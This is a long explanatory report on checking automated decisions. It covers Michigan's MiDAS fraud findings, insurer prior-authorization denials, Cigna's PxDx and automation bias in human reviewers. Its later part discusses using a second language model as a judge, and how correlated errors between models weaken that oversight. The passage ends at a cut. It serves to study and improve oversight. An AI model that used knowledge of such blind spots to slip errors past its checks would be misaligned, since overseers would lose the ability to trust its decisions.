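From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming benefits had committed fraud. The system followed logic trees written in advance. According to Justia's summary of a later court case, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it could find fraud because a claimant had not returned a questionnaire or had chosen certain multiple-choice answers.

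The agency later re-examined 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of the fraud findings, as FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported. Michigan Building Trades (2017) puts the number overturned at 20,965. The re-examined cases were less than half of the 53,633 that the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), so the 93% rate may not hold for all of them.

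*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) gives the results of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's full review. It covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. A reversal means that the finding of fraud was wrong, but the person may still have owed money. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

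At error rates this high, the detection formula requires reviewing only a few files. Three random files would have had a 99.97% chance of including at least one wrong finding if 93% of findings were wrong, and a 99.7% chance if 85% were. Ten files would have made it obvious that most findings were wrong, provided the reviewers could recognise the errors.

That condition matters because many of the errors came from the agency's own rules. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for reversals as of spring 2017, when the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and February and then lost her job would seem to have earned about $460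 a week in March too, while claiming benefits. A reviewer who followed the agency's rules in 2014 would have made the same calculation and agreed with the computer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Another 15% of the reversals depended on new information from the claimant, which was not in the file.

If the fully automated cases had the same mix of errors, a reviewer who used the agency's rules and read only the file would have recognised about 13% of the wrong findings. A random sample of 30 files would still have had a 97% chance of including at least one error the reviewer could recognise. But the reviewer would have estimated the error rate at about 11% instead of 85%, and might have recommended minor corrections when the system needed to be switched off.

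The agency did have warnings. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that the director had the automatic findings switched off after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The court also cited a manager's testimony that he and a colleague had investigated whether the agency tended to treat all overpayments as fraud and had found that it did not. Michigan Public reported that the fund that received penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, which a manager could have taken as a sign that the agency was catching more fraud.

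Appeals were another warning. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But by the agency's figures, appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so some could not appeal in time.

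### Appeals and complaints

Complaints cost little to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. For example, Anthropic's users noticed that Claude's answers had become worse. In Michigan, appeal results correctly suggested that something was badly wrong. However, the share of appeals that succeed does not measure the error rate across all decisions, because people choose whether to appeal.

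Suppose two insurers each deny 10,000 claims. At the first, 500 of those denials are wrong, and at the second, 5,000 are. At each insurer, 500 people appeal, 400 of whom were wrongly denied, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Both insurers overturn 80% of appealed denials, although the second makes ten times as many mistakes as the first.

Figures from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, show how uncertain an error rate estimated from appeals can be. Its insurers require doctors to get approval in advance for many treatments, and both people and software help make these decisions. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers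 fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all denials. If every overturned denial was a mistake and every upheld denial was correct, the error rate among denials could be anything from 9%, if all the uncontested denials were correct, to 98%, if none were.

A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022), the watchdog for the US health department, drew a stratified random sample of 250 advance denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case, and doctors also examined the medical records in some. They found 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The margin of error for a sample this size is roughly four percentage points.

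In the same year, according to KFF, 7.5% of denials were appealed and more than eight in ten of those appeals succeeded, so appeals overturned only a little over 6% of denials. Advisory Board (2022) reports that the insurers themselves had reversed about 3% of the denials in the inspector general's sample. Many patients with a wrong denial apparently never had it corrected.

The overturn rate also depends on how the appeal system works. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. These figures cover only non-urgent requests. In Medicare Advantage, an outside body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds. This may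 encourage insurers to review the first appeal more carefully, so the higher overturn rate could partly reflect better reviewing. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so readers can't tell whether a rate is based on a few cases or thousands.

An overturned denial may have been correct when the insurer made it, since KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied only on appeal. This probably accounts for some reversals, but the inspector general's reviewers also found that insurers had denied some requests over missing documents even though the records already in the file were sufficient.

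CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, responded differently to the 2024 figures. A spokesman quoted by California Insider said that Aetna requires advance approval for fewer services than any competitor and approves more than 95% of "eligible" requests within 24 hours. The same article reports that CVS Health denied more than 10% of requests in Medicare Advantage, so the two figures must measure different things. Fast approvals help patients, but they do not show that the denials were right. CVS Health could provide evidence of that by having outside doctors re-examine a random sample of its denials, including those nobody appealed, and publishing the results.

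## How often human reviewers catch a wrong decision

A random sample gives a good estimate of the error rate only if reviewers can tell which decisions in it are wrong. A lender can check this by measuring its reviewers' sensitivity (the share of wrong decisions they recognise) and their false-alarm rate (the share of correct decisions they mark as wrong).

Take the software fault that makes 1 decision in 2,000 wrong. With perfect reviewers, a random sample of 500 has about a 22% chance of exposing it. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrong decisions they see, the chance falls to:

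1 − (1 − 0.5 ÷ 2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 12%

Finding no errors in a sample is also less reassuring. If reviewers check 500 decisions and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2% rather than 0.6%, so there could be up to 600 wrong decisions a month.

False alarms push the estimate the other way. Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, so that 500 files contain 10 errors, and the reviewers have a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. They will mark about 5 of the 10 wrong decisions and 15 of the 490 correct ones. The lender would conclude that 4% of its decisions are wrong, twice the true rate, even though its reviewers missed half of the errors. If it knows both rates, it can correct the estimate:

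true error rate = (share marked wrong − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The estimated error rate here is (3.94% − 3%) ÷ (50% − 3%) = 2%, but a lender that wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 2% would get 4%. Having a senior colleague recheck the 20 marked files is safer and removes most of the false alarms. It doesn't catch the five missed errors, because they are among the 480 files that nobody rechecks.

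### Following the model's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The lender's reviewer is prone to this bias whenever a file begins with "approved, estimated risk 8%". Researchers first described it in aviation, and much of the recent evidence comes from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was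 right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points.

Only half of the suggestions were wrong, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by roughly 30 points or more where they appeared. However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, and that help may account for some of the gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

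Reviewers might learn from experience to distrust a poor model, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for a particular answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

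People in a pilot got only 47% of the questions right, so participants had little knowledge with which to check the model. A loan reviewer with a written policy has more to check against, but may never learn whether a particular decision was correct.

Part of the problem is anchoring, the tendency to start from an answer one has already seen and adjust too little, whether a person or a machine supplied it. A reviewer who would have put the electrician's risk at 13% might settle on 9% after seeing the champion's estimate of 8%. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people followed human advisers 65% of the time and language models 83% of the time.

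*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly a displayed answer can influence people. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
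|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong.

Results from ordinary work may be less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's text. But that comparison did not use planted errors, so it does not show how the doctors would have handled a wrong assessment.

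### Information the model did not have

A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has little basis for disagreeing with it, as in the Michigan fraud cases where the outcome depended on new information from the claimant.

Reviewers can catch some wrong scores when they have more than the score to go on. Workers at a US child-protection hotline take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and use a computer-generated risk score to help decide whether to "screen in" a case for investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that the workers, who could also draw on the call itself and the administrative records, were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong. When the fault made a score too low, they screened in the case more often than they did for calls that really deserved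 a low score.

The pattern was much weaker for scores that were too high, except in the highest risk band. The researchers also judged errors against the score the system should have shown, which does not establish whether a child was in danger. Still, the workers corrected for part of the fault without knowing it existed.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese small-business lender whose AI model recommends whether to approve each loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. A randomly assigned loan officer then speaks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Across 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, the average profit was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the model.

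That average includes the roughly 43% of loans on which the officers reduced the profit. They did better when they recorded private information that the model lacked, such as a son's willingness to help the borrower with repayments, and worse when they asked for documents that the model had already processed, such as financial statements.

The profit under the model's recommendations is hypothetical, and the calculation may favour the officers. Their credit lines were on average 27% larger than the model recommended, but their profit was only 9% higher. When the model recommended a smaller loan, the calculation does not appear to include what the company could have earned by lending the difference to someone else. The links with private information are more convincing than the average gain, because errors in the estimate are less likely to vary with what an officer wrote in the file.

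Some experimental evidence also supports human discretion. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) on trade credit (businesses letting customers pay later). Half of the participating lenders received extra discretion to depart from an automated recommendation, and their credit risk fell further than the others'.

### Rare errors, time pressure and penalties

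Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because after dozens of clean files they expect the next one to be clean too. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2005 with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

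Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared when volunteers could correct a hasty answer, which suggests that many of the misses were slips of the hand. A loan file takes minutes to read rather than seconds, so the size of the effect in loan review is uncertain. But a reviewer at a lender with a 2% error rate works in conditions much closer to the rare-tool condition than to those of the doctors in Pakistan, where half of the suggestions they received were wrong.

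Time pressure makes it harder for people to depart from a displayed answer. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to respond to a model's prediction about a student's performance. Those with more time rejected more of the wrong predictions. In the Chinese study, officers added less value to the loans they approved in the two busiest hours of the day. The difference was about 0.23% of the amount lent, roughly equal to the officers' average contribution of 0.21%. Fatigue is a plausible explanation but unproven, because busy hours may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

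The evidence on penalties for disagreeing comes mainly from workplaces. At the child-protection hotline, the highest scores made an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor approved an exception. Workers still screened out about a third of these cases, and did so more often when a case had been labeled mandatory by mistake. Needing a supervisor's approval did not stop them from disagreeing, although it may have discouraged some.

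Disagreement can be punished less openly through targets. The Chinese lender displayed its officers' progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who fell behind their colleagues in approvals added less profit. In July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers by giving equal weight to the default rate of past loans and the number of approvals. Private information then became more valuable, and favouritism towards borrowers from an officer's home town did less damage. However, the harm associated with officers' distrust of the model increased, as did the harm from fatigue and falling behind colleagues.

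A lender that pays reviewers by the number of files they close discourages them from marking a decision as wrong, because they must stop to explain why. Paying them for each error they find would encourage false alarms instead.

### Whether explanations help

Seeing how a model reached its answer can make a reviewer worse at spotting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) report experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see how a simple model worked, and others saw only its predictions. Those who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

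Image explanations did little to help clinicians catch a biased model's errors in a 2023 experiment in *JAMA*. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced this by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. Some of these images highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

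In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

This fits the worked example, where an explanation that the electrician has "sufficient income" gives the reviewer almost nothing to check. If the system listed each deposit it counted as income, the reviewer could find the $4,000 insurance payout within seconds.

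A warning about the particular case may work better than an explanation of the model's reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Because they received both cues, the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

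### The argument against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argued from this kind of evidence that people are unable to do what most of these policies expect. Such policies can make matters worse by justifying the use of faulty algorithms and letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff. Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to give the public a chance to review that case.

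A European experiment supports his doubts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy-design group, the fair AI reduced gender bias, but human oversight did not.

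The reason may be reviewers' own preferences rather than blind trust. According to an earlier account by EU Policy Lab (2024), participants largely ignored the advice and followed preferences such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable. A reviewer who did this would make a fair model's decisions less fair.

The hotline workers and the loan officers are the best counterexamples to Green's claim about what people can do. They had information the model lacked and the authority to act on it, and at least some of their corrections were good. However, these examples do not weaken his demand for evidence, because the Chinese lender's officers also made many loans less profitable.

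A reviewer's sensitivity also has no clear value when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), on the European Union's AI law, points out that human overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. It asks whether an employer's overseer would have to accept the AI supplier's interpretation of fairness. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to show either that automation bias influenced a decision or that oversight corrected one. The lender can avoid much of this problem by measuring its reviewers on errors of fact and breaches of its written policy.

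### Deciding first and reviewing twice

In a blind review, the reviewer decides the case before seeing the model's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design with 199 people, along with others that made them think before accepting advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

Even when the decision is hidden, a reviewer can repeat the system's mistake if the file contains figures that the system calculated. The electrician's reviewer should add up her income from the bank statements, because the system's total already includes the mistake. This takes longer. A blind reviewer who disagrees with the champion may also be wrong, so someone else has to settle the disagreements.

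The lender can also have two people review the same files without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they read 500 files:

| | Reviewer B marks wrong | Reviewer B marks correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A marks wrong** | 20 | 15 |
| **Reviewer A marks correct** | 15 | 450 |

They agree on 470 files, or 94%. But each marks 7% of files as wrong, and two people who did this at random would agree on 0.07² + 0.93², or about 87%, of the files. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

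kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers agreed on 94% of the files, but they would be expected to agree on 87% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Much of the 94% agreement could therefore have arisen by chance. The lender should look at the 30 disputed files to see whether its policy is unclear or one reviewer is careless.

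If a third person confirms that all 50 marked decisions are wrong, the overlap also gives a rough estimate of sensitivity. Reviewer A found 20 of reviewer B's 35 errors, or 57%. If A also found 57% of all the errors in the sample, A's 35 errors imply a total of about 61, and both reviewers missed about 11. The true total is probably higher, because both people tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

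High agreement between reviewers does not prove that they are right. Two people who followed Michigan's rule for averaging wages would have agreed every time, even when the rule gave a wrong answer.

Double review is also an inefficient way to find rare faults. If two reviewers each independently recognise half of the errors, together they will catch 75%. They then have a 17% chance of exposing a fault that affects 1 decision in 2,000 if both read the same 500 files, compared with 22% if they split 1,000 files between them. A lender might therefore send one file in ten to a second reviewer to measure agreement, and spend the rest of the reviewers' time on new files.

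### Planted errors

The lender can measure sensitivity directly by mixing files with known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work. Staff might copy a correctly decided application, add a one-off payment to the income figure and record the right decision for the altered file. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of error planted. It may also be too high, because adding 40 files with wrong decisions to a sample of 500 raises the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 9%, which may make reviewers more alert. Spreading the planted files over several months reduces this problem.

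Telling reviewers afterwards which planted errors they missed could also improve their work. People in the study by Jones and colleagues needed this kind of feedback, and planted files can provide it immediately, while a loan's outcome isn't known for a year.

It is less clear how well people can learn a model's weaknesses in advance. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why such training had not fully stopped people from relying too much on language models. They confirmed that models fail in recognisable patterns on two sets of test questions, but concluded that automated methods for finding these patterns need to improve. They also proposed testing whether trained users can anticipate when the model is likely to be wrong. The lender could run this test with its planted files.

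### Override rates and time per case

Recording how often reviewers override the model, and how long they take, takes little effort. Suppose two reviewers each receive 500 random files. One disagrees with the champion model on 15 and spends nine minutes on each file, while the other disagrees on one and spends 40 seconds. Because the files are random, a gap this large almost certainly comes from the reviewers. The slower reviewer may be raising false alarms, but planted errors could show which of them is right.

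In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers, logged what participants did during their tasks and checked how much of the misinformation ended up in their final work. A lender could use its own records in the same way to learn which reviewer habits, such as never opening the bank statements, go with missed errors.

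Time per case can show how little review a decision gets. The US health insurer Cigna has a system, PxDx, that compares the diagnosis code on a bill with a list of the diagnoses for which the company considers that test or treatment necessary. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from company documents and interviews with former officials that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims at a time.

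According to the same documents, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 42 eight-hour days, she would have had ten seconds for each claim, which is too little time to read a patient's records. Cigna evidently had the figures, because it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cigna (2023) responded that the coverage had misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments. In a longer reply, Cigna said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, applies only after the patient has received care, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It also said that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, that it does not profit from denials, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

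Most of Cigna's account is compatible with the reporting. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the system checked about five million claims in two months and paid the rest without delay. But Cigna also says that its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, which is hard to reconcile with 1.2 seconds per claim. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

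The time spent per case doesn't measure how many denials were wrong, since a claim for an unnecessary test may deserve a denial however quickly someone signs it. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Appeals would reveal few such errors, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to contest a PxDx denial.

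A lawsuit over the system is still under way. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had done anything wrong (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026. The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to ask to bring the case on behalf of a wider group.

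## Using a second AI model as the reviewer

If a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 50,000 of the lender's monthly decisions would take about 8,300 hours, the work of about 50 full-time employees. A language model can do it far faster and more cheaply. About half of the respondents to Pan and colleagues' small survey used a judge model.

The lender can use a second model in two ways. It can give a judge model the application, the champion's decision and the lending policy, and ask whether the decision followed the policy. Or it can have another model decide the case without seeing the champion's decision, and send the file to a person whenever the two disagree. In the electrician's case, a judge model might flag the approval because the income figure includes an insurance payout. A second decision-maker might decline the loan, which would send her file to a reviewer. Either way,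 the check works only if the second model correctly judges the cases that the champion gets wrong.

### What a second model offers

The main attraction of a judge model is that it can read every file. A random sample of 500 would probably miss the software fault that makes 25 decisions a month wrong, but a judge model that recognises 70% of those errors will flag 17 or 18 of them. If it also flags 3% of correct decisions, however, it will raise roughly 1,400 false alarms, and staff would have to sort the flags by features such as account type to notice that joint accounts keep appearing.

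A judge model also applies the same instructions to every file. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, delay and disagreement between graders as the main limits of human evaluation. A model's verdict can still change between runs, as the lender's customer replies did, and a model that misreads one kind of payslip may misread every payslip of that kind.

Under good conditions, judge models can come close to expert opinion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had a judge model grade written answers to legal questions, and legal experts scored some of the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The judge and the experts ranked the models in nearly the same order. However, the judge had an expert's reference answer for each question, which a lender does not have for a new loan application.

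The criteria given to the judge also matter. In the same study, models whose answers scored higher for addressing the question tended to score lower for correctness. A lender that asked its judge only whether a reply was relevant and helpful could end up preferring the less accurate model.

### When both models are wrong

Correlated errors are errors that two models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong about a case is:

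P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

The product e₁e₂ is the probability if the errors are independent. The remainder is the covariance, the extra overlap that comes from the correlation.

Suppose each model makes the wrong yes/no decision on 5% of applications. With independent errors, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of applications, which is 5% of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 3.1%, which is 62% of its errors. For the lender's 50,000 applications, this means:

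| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Errors the second model shares | 125 | 1,550 |
| Errors that disagreement exposes | 2,375 (95%) | 950 (38%) |
| Cases sent to a person | 4,750 | 1,900 |
| Cases on which the models agree | 90.5% | 96.2% |

The two models agree more often when their errors are correlated. Agreement is then 96% instead of 90.5%, although neither model is any more accurate. A manager might mistake the higher figure for a sign that both models are accurate. The reviewers must also recognise the errors they receive. If they recognise 60%, they would correct only about 570 of the 950 errors.

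Two models that are both wrong about a yes/no decision always agree, but when there are more possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways. If the correct refund is $65 and one model offers $40 while the other offers $90, the disagreement sends the case to a person. For such decisions, the lender also needs to know how often the models give the same answer when both are wrong.

### How often models share their errors

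*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, which covered 71 language models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so the 60% does not correspond to a correlation of 0.6 in the formula.

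Buying the second model from a different company may help less than a lender hopes. On Helm, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, with more accurate models making more similar errors even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, using a different measure of similarity that accounts for accuracy and for the probability each model gives to each answer.

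In the Colombian-law test, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. They included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as well as much weaker models. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions were flawed because they asked about a document the models had not received, and one contained inconsistent figures. A lender's two models could likewise fail together if both received the same incomplete file.

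Predicting default is more like forecasting than answering a legal question. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and all three models tended to put the probability too high. But the correlation probably overstates how much the models share the same faults. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event adds to every forecaster's error. Two people who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

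The most useful evidence for a yes/no check comes from newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs with known answers. They were right 92% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The errors of a leading commercial model and a smaller open-weight model (one whose developer has published its internal parameters) had an average correlation of only 0.07, but the smaller models were right only 66% of the time.

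Putting these averages into the formula shows what a second model would do for a first model that makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases:

| Second model | Errors exposed | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 65 |
| Smaller model, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 348 |
| Imaginary leading model with independent errors | 74 | 147 |

The smaller model exposes more errors, but people must read over five times as many files to find them. A business with few reviewers might reasonably prefer the leading model, as long as the business does not assume that cases where the two models agree have been checked.

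Stronger models can also leave fewer errors undetected in total, even though a larger proportion of their errors overlap. Two models with 5% error rates and an error correlation of 0.6 are both wrong on 3.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two models with 15% error rates and a correlation of 0.2. So the research gives no reason to use weak models throughout.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to business decisions, because most of the evidence comes from questions with one agreed answer. The closest test to ordinary business use is Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 language models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves and compared the differences between each model's ratings and their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.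 Part of this correlation could come from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating would make every model appear wrong in the same direction.

These studies compared language models with one another. A lender whose champion is a conventional credit-scoring model might find that a language model makes rather different errors, although both would still go wrong if they received the same incorrect income figure. The lender can check this on its own decisions. Suppose reviewers find 30 champion errors in a random sample of 600 files, and the second model made the same wrong decision in 19 of those 30 cases. The proportion of champion errors that the second model shared is 63%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 78%. The sample must include cases on which the models agreed, because shared errors occur only in those cases.

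### Panels of judge models

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, and the number of independent votes they were worth was:

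k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with over 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

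A majority vote can also let weaker models outvote a better one. In the Colombian-law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Hossain and colleagues compared a panel of leading and smaller models with a panel of the three leading models. The mixed panel's majority was less accurate on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

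Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence also makes comparisons look more certain than they are, just as counting two loans to one customer separately would. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies in samples of 100 pairs, with ten judges voting on each pair. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

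### Judges that favour similar models

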